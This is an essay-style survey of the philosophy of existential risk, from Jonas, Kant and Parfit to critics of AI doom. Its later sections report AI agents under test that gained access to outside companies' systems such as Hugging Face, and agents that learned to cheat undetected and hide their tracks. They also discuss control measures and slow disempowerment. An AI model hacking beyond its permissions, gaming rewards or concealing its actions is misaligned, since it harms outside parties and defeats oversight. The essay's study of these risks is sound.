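There is better evidence that people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake. In the early 1990s William Desvousges and colleagues asked Americans how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. One group was told that 2,000 birds were at stake, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Hypothetical payments for birds are very different from guilt about destroying a city, but the pattern is what Anders would have predicted.

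As a remedy, he told his readers to practise stretching their imagination until it came closer to what they could do, and not to be ashamed of being afraid. It is less clear whether this calls for a new ethics. A person can hold the correct principle that 200,000 deaths are far worse than 2,000 and still feel no difference. The problem is then with motivation rather than the principle, and arithmetic and well-designed institutions might correct it better than exercises in feeling.

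### Four assumptions in earlier ethics

Jonas thought that the principles were at fault too. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that celebrates human cleverness. In it, people cross stormy seas, plough the earth and trap birds and fish. But the earth in the chorus never tires, and Jonas read the sea as never running out of fish. On his reading, people could ruin a city or one another, but they needed no moral rules about nature as a whole because they couldn't do it lasting damage.

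Jonas found four features in all earlier ethics, slightly reworded below.

1. Using tools on the non-human world raised no moral questions, except in medicine.
2. Morality concerned how people treat one another and themselves.
3. Human nature was constant, and technology could not remake it.
4. The good and harm that mattered lay close to the act in space and time, and people left distant consequences to chance, fate or providence.

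Given these assumptions, moral knowledge was fairly easy to acquire. The neighbour in "love thy neighbour" is someone alive now and nearby. The philosopher Immanuel Kant held that ordinary people need no science to know what is right. If someone acted carefully and with good intentions, nobody blamed them for unintended effects that appeared much later.

Jonas argued that modern technology had undone all four. Its scale lets people damage the whole biosphere, which makes them responsible for it. He asked, but did not settle, whether nature has a claim on us for its own sake as well as for ours. Biology had undermined the assumption of a fixed human nature, since by 1973 scientists were discussing how to slow ageing, control behaviour with drugs or electrodes, and alter the genes of future people. If everyone lived far longer, for instance, they would have to have far fewer children. Jonas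 said that earlier ethics offered no way to judge whether longer lives would be worth having so few young people, because nobody had ever had the choice.

The loss of the fourth assumption matters most for existential danger. Some effects of technology are global, irreversible and cumulative. The first factory owners to burn coal, for example, hardly changed the air, but every later owner added to the pollution already there. People now make decisions about coal in conditions the first owners never faced, so the first owners' experience is a poor guide. Jonas concluded that technology keeps moving people into situations without precedent. Giddens later made a similar point about manufactured risk, and Bostrom about the limits of trial and error. Jonas added that a long series of steps, each harmless enough, may eventually destroy the conditions that made the series possible.

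Our power to act exceeds our ability to predict the consequences, and Jonas drew two conclusions from this. First, finding out the consequences is a duty in its own right, much more than it was when they stayed small. Second, since nobody can fully meet this duty, people must also admit what they don't know and treat their ignorance, which used to serve as an excuse for having acted, as a reason for restraint.

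### A duty that Kant's test does not supply

Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws. One of his examples is a false promise to repay a loan. If everyone short of money made such promises, nobody would believe them, so the principle could not work as a universal law.

Jonas saw no contradiction in a generation deciding to live as well as it can and let humanity end with it. One can consistently think that humanity will one day end, or that people alive now will gain their happiness through the misery or non-existence of later people. Sacrificing the present for the future would be just as consistent. Kant's test determines which principles all members of a community of rational beings could follow. It presupposes that community, so it can't show that the community ought to go on existing.

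Kantians have some answers to this objection. Jonas considered only whether a universal law would contradict itself, but Kant also asked whether a rational being could want it. He thought no rational being could want a world in which everybody neglected their talents, and perhaps none could want an end to reason either. In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant wrote that without human beings all creation would be a mere desert with no final purpose. His rule against using people merely as means would also condemn most ways of killing everyone. Jonas's objection is most convincing for an extinction in which nobody is murdered or deceived.

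Jonas proposed a new imperative, which he worded in several ways. In one version, the effects of what people do must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". In another, people must not compromise the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely on earth. By "genuine" he meant more than bare survival, since he wanted the world to have inhabitants "worthy of the human name". He therefore shared some of Heidegger's worries, such as the prospect of a population kept contented by drugs or electrodes.

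Another difference from Kant is that Jonas addressed his imperative to public policy rather than to individuals. Kant's question "what if everyone did that?" is a thought experiment, so it doesn't matter whether anyone else will do the same. Jonas was concerned with what really happens when millions of people act, and one person's conduct makes almost no difference to that. A private resolution to behave well would not stop the forces that drive technology forward on his account. According to Theis (2019), these include competition, population growth, the hope of an ever better life and the wish to rule and control.

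Governments answer to the living. Jonas wrote in 1973 that "the non-existent has no lobby", and that by the time later generations could complain, the culprits would be gone. Some legislatures have since tried to address this. Wales, for example, passed a law in 2015 that created a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews the decisions of public bodies and makes recommendations. This gives future generations some representation, but the commissioner cannot veto anything.

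### Fear as a method, and a ban on certain bets

In 1973 Jonas doubted that fear could help much. He thought it worked well enough for disasters that might still hit us but failed for distant ones, especially since their beginnings look innocent. He gave fear a much larger role in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984). He called his method the "heuristics of fear", a heuristic being a method for finding things out.

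Jonas's ethics gives people two duties, to imagine the distant effects of what they are doing and to let what they imagine affect them. Neither happens by itself, because nobody spontaneously fears for strangers three centuries from now. In effect, Jonas turned Anders's exercises in imagination into an obligation.

On this view, fear reveals what matters. According to *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004), Jonas held that we notice the value of something only when it is in danger of disappearing. *Heurystyka strachu* (Franzini Tibaldeo, 2015) treats fear as an ambivalent emotion that can guide people towards responsibility. Many readers of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, for example, may never have asked themselves what is valuable apart from pleasure, but a society that keeps everyone happy with drugs horrifies them, and they learn something about their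 own values from that horror.

The method is limited because fear shows what people care about, not how likely the feared event is. People were also frightened of early railways, for example. Jonas knew that predictions about the far future are unreliable, so he proposed that when the stakes are high enough, people should give more weight to a prediction of doom than to an equally uncertain prediction of bliss.

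Claremont Review of Books' *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* quotes Jonas's further rule that no one may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole" in the hazards of action. The reviewer reads this as an attack on meliorism, the belief that people must improve the human lot whatever the consequences. Jonas granted that a statesman may risk a nation's existence in a war to prevent something just as bad. He would not allow the same risk for the sake of progress, because people can live without the greatest good but not with the greatest evil.

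If a technology would double everyone's healthy lifespan but carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending humanity, many people would at least want to weigh the benefit against the risk. Jonas would refuse to, because we can manage without the longer lives.

Jonas's ban on staking humanity's existence gives no guidance when every option does so. If a dangerous technology were also the best protection against an engineered plague, humanity's existence would be at stake whether or not people built it. The ban would also forbid almost everything if it covered the tiniest conceivable chance, so formal precautionary rules usually set some threshold of plausibility. Jonas's rule is clearest when one option is dangerous, the other is merely less comfortable, and we can tell which is which.

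### Parfit and the people who would never have existed

The British philosopher Derek Parfit reached a related conclusion about conventional morality without relying on Heidegger or Jonas. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he pointed out that who comes to exist depends on very small things. If your parents had conceived a few months later, their child would have been somebody else. Major policies change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations the whole population consists of different people. Parfit asked how many people could truthfully say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

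He imagined a community that must choose between two energy policies. The riskier one gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for a century and involves burying nuclear waste. The waste is safe for at least three hundred years, but much later an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at around the age of forty. Their lives up to then were worth living.

It seems obvious that the community did something wrong, but the non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom it wronged. Under the safer policy, different people would have met and had children, so the victims would never have existed. Burying the waste therefore did not make them worse off. If an act is wrong only when it makes somebody worse off, burying the waste was not wrong.

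Parfit concluded that the principle must be incomplete. He suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. But this does not cover cases where the numbers differ, the most extreme of which is human extinction. He looked for a general theory that would cover every case and admitted that he had not found one.

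Other philosophers think the problem is less serious because we can wrong people without making them worse off. James Woodward (1986) gave the example of an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because he is black. The plane crashes, so the refusal saved his life, but the airline still wronged him. By the same reasoning, the radiation victims could have had a right that nobody bury dangerous waste near them. This reply is promising for people who will exist and suffer, but it doesn't help with extinction, which leaves nobody behind whose rights it could have violated.

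Parfit's argument therefore supports Jonas on one point, that rules about harming particular people do not explain everything that seems wrong about gambling with the distant future. It does not support Jonas's own solution, and it applies less to the people already alive when a catastrophe happens. An AI system that killed everyone next year would kill identifiable people, and condemning that does not require solving any puzzle about identity.

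### Whether utilitarianism already covered the future

Center for Humans and Nature's *Life and the Ethics of Responsibility* accepts Jonas's claim that traditional ethics lacks the resources to cope with modern technology. The claim is too sweeping as history. Edmund Burke wrote in 1790 that society is a partnership between the living, the dead and those not yet born. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that the time at which people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, so utilitarians must care about posterity as much as about their contemporaries. His ethics was therefore not limited to the here and now. Utilitarians also avoid the non-identity problem, because they compare how good outcomes are and don't need to identify a particular person who was harmed.

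Jonas could reply that utilitarians care about humanity only as long as human life contains enough happiness. If they came to expect more misery than joy, they would have to welcome a painless end to humanity. Jonas wanted humanity to continue even if unhappiness permanently outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. Utilitarians will also accept a small chance of extinction for a large enough benefit, whereas he would not. He could also object that adding up consequences is a poor guide if people cannot foresee them.

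Not all of these differences favour Jonas. It is far from obvious that people should keep humanity going through centuries of misery that they could foresee and prevent. He can soften this by pointing to the word "genuine", but then he has to say how bad life may become before it stops being genuinely human, which brings back the question of quality of life. His distrust of prediction is easier to accept, and utilitarians can accept it too. The new parts of his ethics are the unconditional duty to ensure that humanity exists and the refusal to trade it against anything else.

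### Whether the duty needs metaphysics

An unconditional duty requires strong support, and in 1973 Jonas admitted that he did not know how to provide it. The science that gave us our powers had also taught us to see nature, and then ourselves, as without value. He wondered whether an ethics strong enough to restrain those powers was possible without the idea of the sacred, but he thought religion no longer had enough influence over people to supply it.

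By 1979 Jonas had a secular answer. A living thing, unlike a stone, has to keep taking in matter to stay alive, so it has needs and pursues purposes. Jonas held that a world with purposes in it is better than one without. He thought human beings are special because they can take responsibility for other beings, and that their first responsibility is to ensure that someone capable of responsibility continues to exist. His model was a newborn baby, whose helplessness puts an obligation on anyone nearby before any contract or argument. Young, in *Hans Jonas*, summarises the theory as relying on nature's "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life, which Jonas takes to be good in itself.

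Each step is open to doubt. Biologists explain how conscious animals evolved without supposing that nature was aiming at them. Even if nature had been, it wouldn't follow that we ought to help, because what nature does doesn't settle what people should do. Jonas also assumed that having purposes is always better than not having them, which someone who thinks the suffering in existence could outweigh its value will reject. His argument from the baby is better than his argument from biology, but it shows a duty to a child who exists, not a duty to have children.

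A less ambitious foundation may support most of what Jonas wanted to establish. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked readers to imagine that they will live out their normal lives but that everyone else will die thirty days after them. He thought most of us would lose interest in much of what we now do, such as cancer research, because it has a point only if others come after us. This gives living people a reason to want humanity to continue, without requiring a theory of purposes in nature. But the reason depends on what living people care about. Scheffler's argument would give little reason to a generation that did not mind being the last, whereas Jonas wanted a duty that would bind even that generation.

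The difference may be small in practice, because hardly anyone wants to be in the last generation. Governments can act on a widely shared concern even if philosophers disagree about whether it amounts to an unconditional duty.

### Whether fear leads to rule by experts

If the danger is remote and technical, and voters mostly look after their own interests, it may seem best to put someone in charge who understands the danger and can overrule them. Jonas partly followed this reasoning. He considered whether a well-meaning tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices more easily than a democracy, and whether its rulers might have to deceive the public for its own good. Critics called this eco-authoritarianism. His defenders read these passages as an exercise in the heuristics of fear, which shows readers the kind of government they may end up with unless they choose restraint while they still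 can.

The defence is a plausible reading of Jonas, but rulers can exploit fear whatever he intended. A government that has convinced people their survival is threatened can justify almost any measure, and if no disaster follows, it can claim the credit. Permanent emergency rule could become the kind of lasting tyranny that Bostrom and Greaves count as a catastrophe.

Jonas's own premises support a better reply. In 1973 he wrote that the decisions technology forces on us require supreme wisdom and that nobody has it. If so, experts lack it too, which is a reason not to give any small group powers that others can't take back. *The Heuristics of Fear* also holds that knowledge of complex matters involves practice, imagination, dialogue and critical thinking as well as theory. The public can still decide which risks to take after experts explain what might happen.

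### Jonas and artificial intelligence

In 2023 several AI company leaders signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Philosophers have since returned to Jonas's writing on nuclear weapons and ecological ruin, partly because he tried to explain why extinction would be bad, which the statement presupposes.

Parts of his account apply directly to AI. Developers train systems whose behaviour they cannot fully predict, which is the lag between power and foresight that he described. His ban also bears on the most common argument for pressing ahead, that AI will cure diseases and make everyone richer. He would have said that nobody may risk humanity's existence for improvements, however large. The argument that a rival will build the same thing anyway is harder for him to answer, because on that argument the choice is between two dangers.

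In a 1953 essay on cybernetics, the study of self-regulating systems, Jonas discussed a torpedo that steers itself towards a ship. He argued that the torpedo serves a purpose but has none of its own, because it has no needs and nothing is at stake for it. If he was right and the same holds for AI, a world in which AI systems had replaced humanity would contain nobody capable of responsibility, and Jonas would have to count it as the end of everything he wanted to protect. Greaves is more willing to accept successors without feelings. This disagreement does not affect how dangerous AI is, because a machine can do harm without having purposes of its own.

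Jonas's account fits AI least well on the question of who is acting. He wrote that in the age of technology individual actors don't matter, only the aggregate. That is roughly true of air pollution, to which almost everyone contributes a little. But only a small number of companies build frontier models, and they have identifiable directors who decide what to train and when to release it. If one of those decisions led to disaster, an old-fashioned charge of recklessness against particular people would make sense.

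## The view that the danger lies in institutions and uses

Some critics think that because a few companies decide what to train and when to release it, the danger lies in those companies and in whoever uses their products, rather than in AI itself. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, but most accept that AI can do serious damage. They think the remedies are largely familiar ones, such as legal liability, human rights and democratic control.

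### Whether tools are neutral

The simplest argument for this view is the neutrality thesis, which holds that tools have no values and that only their users can act well or badly. A surgeon and a murderer can use the same knife. The American philosopher Joseph Pitt defended the thesis in *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"* (2014), where he challenged anyone who thinks an object contains values to show where they are. On this view, a bridge contains steel and concrete, while the hopes and prejudices behind it belong to the people who designed it or paid for it.

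*At a glance*, a guide to essays by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, compares trying to make an AI model that can't be misused to trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things. For example, a model that writes a polite email about an unpaid invoice may have no way to tell whether the sender is a shopkeeper or a fraudster.

The best-known reply predates Pitt's article. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that a design can favour some people over others no matter who uses it. His most famous example is the low bridges over Long Island's parkways. He said the planner Robert Moses had ordered them built low to keep buses, and therefore poor and black New Yorkers, from reaching the beach. Later writers disputed the story, partly because the parkways already banned buses.

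Winner's stronger example is a tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed. It picked tomatoes cheaply but cost too much for small farms. The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs by the late 1970s. Winner didn't think anyone had plotted this, and it would have happened even if every farmer who bought a harvester had been kind. He also thought some technologies practically require a certain kind of politics. A state with atomic bombs, for example, needs a strict chain of command to control them, however democratic it is otherwise.

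The thesis becomes too weak to settle anything practical if Pitt defends it, as he could, by saying that the harvester still had no values and that the university and the market did the harm. Anyone who wanted to protect the small growers would have had to change the machine or help them afford it, because changing the users' intentions would have achieved nothing. The thesis fits AI agents even less well, because an agent chooses steps that its user never asked for. Its makers and users may still bear all the moral responsibility, as an owner does when a dog bites someone, but it doesn't follow that the danger comes only from their intentions.

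Most critics who locate the danger in institutions are closer to Winner than to Pitt. They think that AI matters a great deal but that its effects depend on who owns it and what rules the owners must follow.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its most developed form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use the title phrase to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should control, and reject the picture of it as something like a separate species. In 2025 they thought that controlling it would require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

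Their prediction relies on how slowly new technologies spread. Inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use the product are separate steps, each with its own delays. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides published by the World Bank, Narayanan illustrates the steps with software. Large language models are the invention and an AI code editor is a product. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. People adapt their habits only later to what the product makes possible, which here might be software tailored to each user.

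Electricity is the usual precedent. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called existential threats a valid worry and said he was glad people were researching them. But he thought there were many bottlenecks between more capable AI and such effects.

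The journalist Derek Thompson doubts that earlier technologies are a good guide to AI. He points out that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses, whereas AI might help create more powerful AI. If it did, dangerous capabilities could arrive faster than laws and governments could adapt.

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. A hospital may take ten years to reorganise itself around AI, but a criminal can use a new model to attack that hospital on the day the model comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted this in May 2026 in *AI as Normal Technology*, the newsletter that continues their essay. They said their argument about misuse depends instead on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. The history of electricity doesn't show which side a new AI capability will help more.

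### Capability, power and resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor have a separate answer to the fear that AI will take control. They distinguish an AI system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world. A system might write an excellent plan for running a port but be unable to operate the cranes. People decide how much power it gets when they give it passwords, money or machinery. They can monitor it, require approval for certain actions and shut it down. A system that pursued its goals recklessly would probably show this in minor tasks first, and its owner would then be foolish to trust it with important ones. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

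This is a good answer to anyone who argues directly from great intelligence to world domination. It is less convincing against the slow route to disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues, in which competition gives every firm a reason to hand over more power than it would like. It also assumes that a system has only the power people meant to give it, but a system that is good at hacking may acquire more.

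For catastrophic risks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is fatal. Governments could, for instance, help hospitals and power companies fix software flaws faster, or require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to check who is ordering it. The alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has needed a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and it was partly enforceable because enriched uranium is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no comparable bottleneck for AI, because the core techniques are widely known and rival states can catch up with the best models within months.

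They think such restrictions need especially strong justification, and even stronger justification if a measure responds to harms that have not yet happened, restricts people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses the normal process of making law. Ordinary policymaking also has problems, and they concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience.

Resilience works well against harms that a society can absorb, but Bostrom's objection to trial and error still applies to extinction. Screening DNA orders helps in either case, since it can stop an attack before it starts. Anyone who relies on resilience alone must assume that smaller disasters will give enough warning before one too large to survive.

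### What changed after the summer of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other companies' systems, most prominently those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) explained in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* how these incidents affected their view.

They agreed with security specialists that OpenAI had taken inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also think extra money is more likely to help if companies spend it on control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do, than if they spend it on alignment. Companies need research into better controls, usable tools based on existing research, and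 managers who make sure staff use them.

They also admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model, and that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how uneven AI progress is, so the speed of improvement in areas such as hacking surprised them.

The mistake about testing weakens their original argument the most, because slow adoption offers no protection from a model that does damage before its release. They also now describe controlling AI agents as an unsolved problem, and say that people will be able to control more capable agents only with enough investment. This is compatible with their earlier claim that no breakthrough is necessary, since steady research might be enough, but it is much less reassuring.

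Kapoor and Narayanan still think AI's dangers will grow gradually enough for people to react. They believe the incidents support this, because the public found out about the agents' behaviour while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. That is some evidence for their view, but people can only react to incidents they know about. An agent that hid its tracks well would not appear in the record, so the record can't show that every dangerous agent will be clumsy at first.

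*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, takes a harder line. (P(doom) is slang for an estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe.) Its two writers are long-standing critics of environmental alarmism and claim no special knowledge of AI. They trace the attack on Hugging Face to how OpenAI trained and tested its agents. Undetected cheating earned rewards during training, so the agents learned to cheat and to cover it up. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The essay compares such tests to test flights, which push an aircraft to extremes to find out when it will fail.

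This explains the behaviour without supposing that the agents have a will of their own, but people who worry about misalignment don't need to suppose that either. A standard example of their worry is a system that cheats because its training happened to reward cheating. The comparison with test flights isn't quite right, because Hugging Face was an outside company that had not agreed to take part. The essay also calls misalignment an incoherent idea because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys by hacking a website. Many people do use the word loosely, but Grey and Segerie classify the first case as misuse, and separating misuse from misalignment removes the contradiction.

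### A review of 81 academic papers

Other critics, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), reviewed the academic literature on existential risk from AI and asked what the papers take for granted. On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction" combined with AI, as well as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". The search returned 233 results, or 188 without duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after closer reading. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper.

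Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treat AI as a rival to humans and measure its progress by games and tests. A considerable share link loss of control to AI becoming conscious or self-aware, usually without explaining how this would happen. The papers often give poor definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Many also make numerical predictions. One argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another suggests that one type of AI system could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make speculation look objective.

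Bareis and colleagues' most striking finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data centres, investment and political conditions that any powerful AI would depend on. One of the few exceptions is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that shortages of resources and the laws of physics would slow any rapid growth in machine intelligence. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to start from how AI is embedded in society today. They list questions to ask of any prediction, such as who owns the infrastructure, whether the predictor assumes continued growth, and whether the predictor has a financial or political interest in the answer.

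The questions are useful, and a forecast that ignores chips and electricity is incomplete. But Bareis and colleagues go further than their review supports when they conclude that AI existential risks are better described as speculative "wishful-worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers should prioritise. Weak arguments in a set of papers don't show that the papers' conclusion is false, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can prove or disprove such futures. Their findings are also hard to weigh because they write "many" or "a considerable proportion" without giving counts.

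Bareis and colleagues note that books, blogs and other work without peer review dominate this debate, so their search missed much of the best-known material on either side. The search dates from September 2024, before the incidents of 2026 and papers such as *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about how AI fits into economies and states. The criticism of papers that rely on machine consciousness doesn't affect the argument from instrumental convergence, which applies equally to systems that aren't conscious.

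### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

A more political objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that are already happening. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, the philosophers Agar and Vilaça (2025) explain how it might do so. Conservationists know that the public cares more about a charismatic species like the Siberian tiger than about the sandy blind mole-rat, although both are endangered. Agar and Vilaça think threats differ in the same way. Climate change is not charismatic, but a hostile superintelligence is, largely thanks to Skynet, the AI that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films.

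They combine this with the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so more worry about one danger leaves less for others. They then distinguish intrinsic reasons for a change in worry, which come from new evidence about the danger, from extrinsic ones. The success of ChatGPT was an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence, whereas a new *Terminator* film would be an extrinsic one. As a remedy, they suggest "imagination insurance", which means asking people from many cultures to think of threats that Hollywood has overlooked.

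This explains how people could come to worry too much, but it doesn't show that they do. Showing that would require knowing how much worry is warranted, and Agar and Vilaça grant that superintelligence is possible but don't estimate the risk. They also admit that an extrinsic cause can bring worry closer to the right level. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) depicted climate change very unrealistically, but it may have made people take a real problem more seriously. The *Terminator* films might have done the same for AI.

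The AI expert Jerry Kaplan went further after the Hugging Face incident. In an interview with Mounk, *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, he called existential risk from AI made up, said it was prominent mainly because of science fiction, and compared it to the risk that aliens will land tomorrow. The comparison is weak because people are spending billions of dollars to develop AI, and no similar effort is making an alien landing more likely.

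Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of AI catastrophe diverts concern from present harms, in three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. There is similar evidence on whether one worry displaces another more generally. Darrick Evensen and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, and found little sign that the pandemic had made them less concerned about climate change.

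These studies count against the claim that members of the public can worry about only one thing at a time. They are much weaker evidence about legislators, who have limited time, or funders, who have limited money. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) report that the foundation Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research. They also report that one of its fellowships placed an adviser with a US senator who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that people worried about extinction have money and influence. It doesn't show diversion, because the paper gives no evidence that the money or the senator's time would otherwise have gone to present harms.

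Concern about extinction might also divert attention from other future dangers. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that the debate concentrates on extinction at the expense of lesser catastrophes. Its example is a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. This criticism is fair if officials treat a disaster as acceptable because some people would survive it. But the same precautions, such as keeping AI away from nuclear weapons, reduce the risk of both extinction and lesser catastrophes.

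### Whether the speaker's motive matters

Many critics add that extinction talk serves the people who build AI. In a 2024 article, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres traced the race to build AGI to a "TESCREAL bundle" of seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argued that these movements share ideas and members, and inherit much from twentieth-century eugenics. In their account, those who promise a utopia through AGI and those who fear extinction from it belong largely to the same circles, and both groups make AGI seem like the most important project in history.

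Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient worry for companies, because their profits are safe if AI stays controllable and irrelevant if it kills everyone. A company can therefore look responsible by funding safety research while avoiding accountability for more immediate harms. Fortune (2026) raised a similar suspicion about the phrase "going rogue", since a public that thinks of AI agents as autonomous may forget that people built them. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, the writer Cal Newport thought the big AI story of the summer should have been the uncertain finances of AI companies rather than rogue agents.

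These suspicions are reasonable, but the companies' interests are more mixed than the critics suggest. The argument about profits doesn't account for fear leading to costly rules. California's bill SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft because of its worries about catastrophe, would have made safety tests mandatory and held companies liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. Critics also tend to group together people who disagree. Bareis and colleagues credit the investor Marc Andreessen's political connections with helping bring existential risk into US policy, but Andreessen's 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk" among the ideas he considers enemies of progress.

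A motive doesn't make a claim false. Tobacco companies had an obvious motive to deny that smoking causes cancer, but medical evidence, not their motive, proved them wrong. Motives matter more when the speaker's word is the only evidence. If a company announces that its unreleased model is dangerously powerful and lets nobody check, its interest in seeming important is a good reason to doubt the claim. The argument that a system with an open-ended goal would seek resources is different because anyone can examine its premises, whoever put it forward.

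The same test applies to the critics. *AI is not normal technology*, a forum post, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. The author admits to sharing that wish and may be right about why the essay is popular, but the reason for its popularity has no bearing on whether AI is normal.

### Whether accumulating harms join the two camps

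Accumulative risk seems to offer the two camps some common ground, because critics want governments to deal now with many of the smaller harms that Kasirzadeh thought could add up to an existential catastrophe. Loi and colleagues themselves suggest a path of this kind, in which violations of human rights could weaken democracy, a weakened democracy would be worse at coordinating, and a society that can't coordinate could not respond to an existential threat. They consider this about as plausible as catastrophe through misaligned AI and think longtermists neglect it because it is harder to model.

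They admit that only empirical research could show how common this bias is. They also need evidence for their own path, which they describe in a single line without giving any reason to think each step is likely. Critics who reject speculative chains of events that end in a robot takeover should not be more willing to accept a chain because it begins with human rights.

Someone who fears extinction and someone who cares only about present injustice can both support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and limits on corporate power, but they will still disagree about how to spend a fixed budget. A regulator might have to choose, for example, between checking hiring software for racial bias and testing whether a frontier model can evade its controls. The regulator can't learn from the theory of accumulative risk how much the bias checks would reduce the risk of catastrophe.

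### Accountability, rights and democratic control

These critics think existing moral ideas are enough if people apply them seriously. Loi and colleagues want policy to start from rights, which they think nobody may override just because a calculation shows a large benefit elsewhere. This includes assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, investigating discrimination and the working conditions of people who train AI, and giving affected communities a say. They also take long-term risks into account, calling for "robust guardrails for the uncertain future". Some papers in the 81-paper review also begin with what needs protection, such as life, safety and autonomy, instead of trying to define intelligence.

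This approach does not favour leaving AI unregulated. In a review for the online journal Jotwell, a legal scholar points out that the normal-technology essay's argument against drastic measures does not count against laws on present harms, such as deepfakes or environmental damage. Besides liability, Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to meet standards for how they organise safety work.

Under a rights-based ethics, extinction would be wrong because it would violate everyone's right to life. But accountability after the event may not do enough to prevent it. A company can pay damages only up to what it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit is a weak deterrent against a disaster that would cost far more, and after extinction nobody would be left to sue. For the largest dangers, accountability has to include inspections, mandatory tests or licences that apply before anyone suffers harm. Many critics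 accept such rules. However, the rules would restrict companies because of harms that have not yet happened, which is one of the features that Kapoor and Narayanan think calls for especially strong justification.

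## The view that expected value already covers extinction

Loi and colleagues do not want a calculation of benefits to override anyone's rights. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences, think such a calculation is the right way to decide, and many of them think it already accounts for how bad extinction would be. They estimate how much value the future will contain if humanity survives, multiply it by how much a policy reduces the risk of extinction, and compare the result with what else the money could do. A transport department uses the same method to decide whether a crash barrier is worth building. On this view, extinction involves larger numbers but requires no new principles, so Jonas's imperative is unnecessary.

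### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

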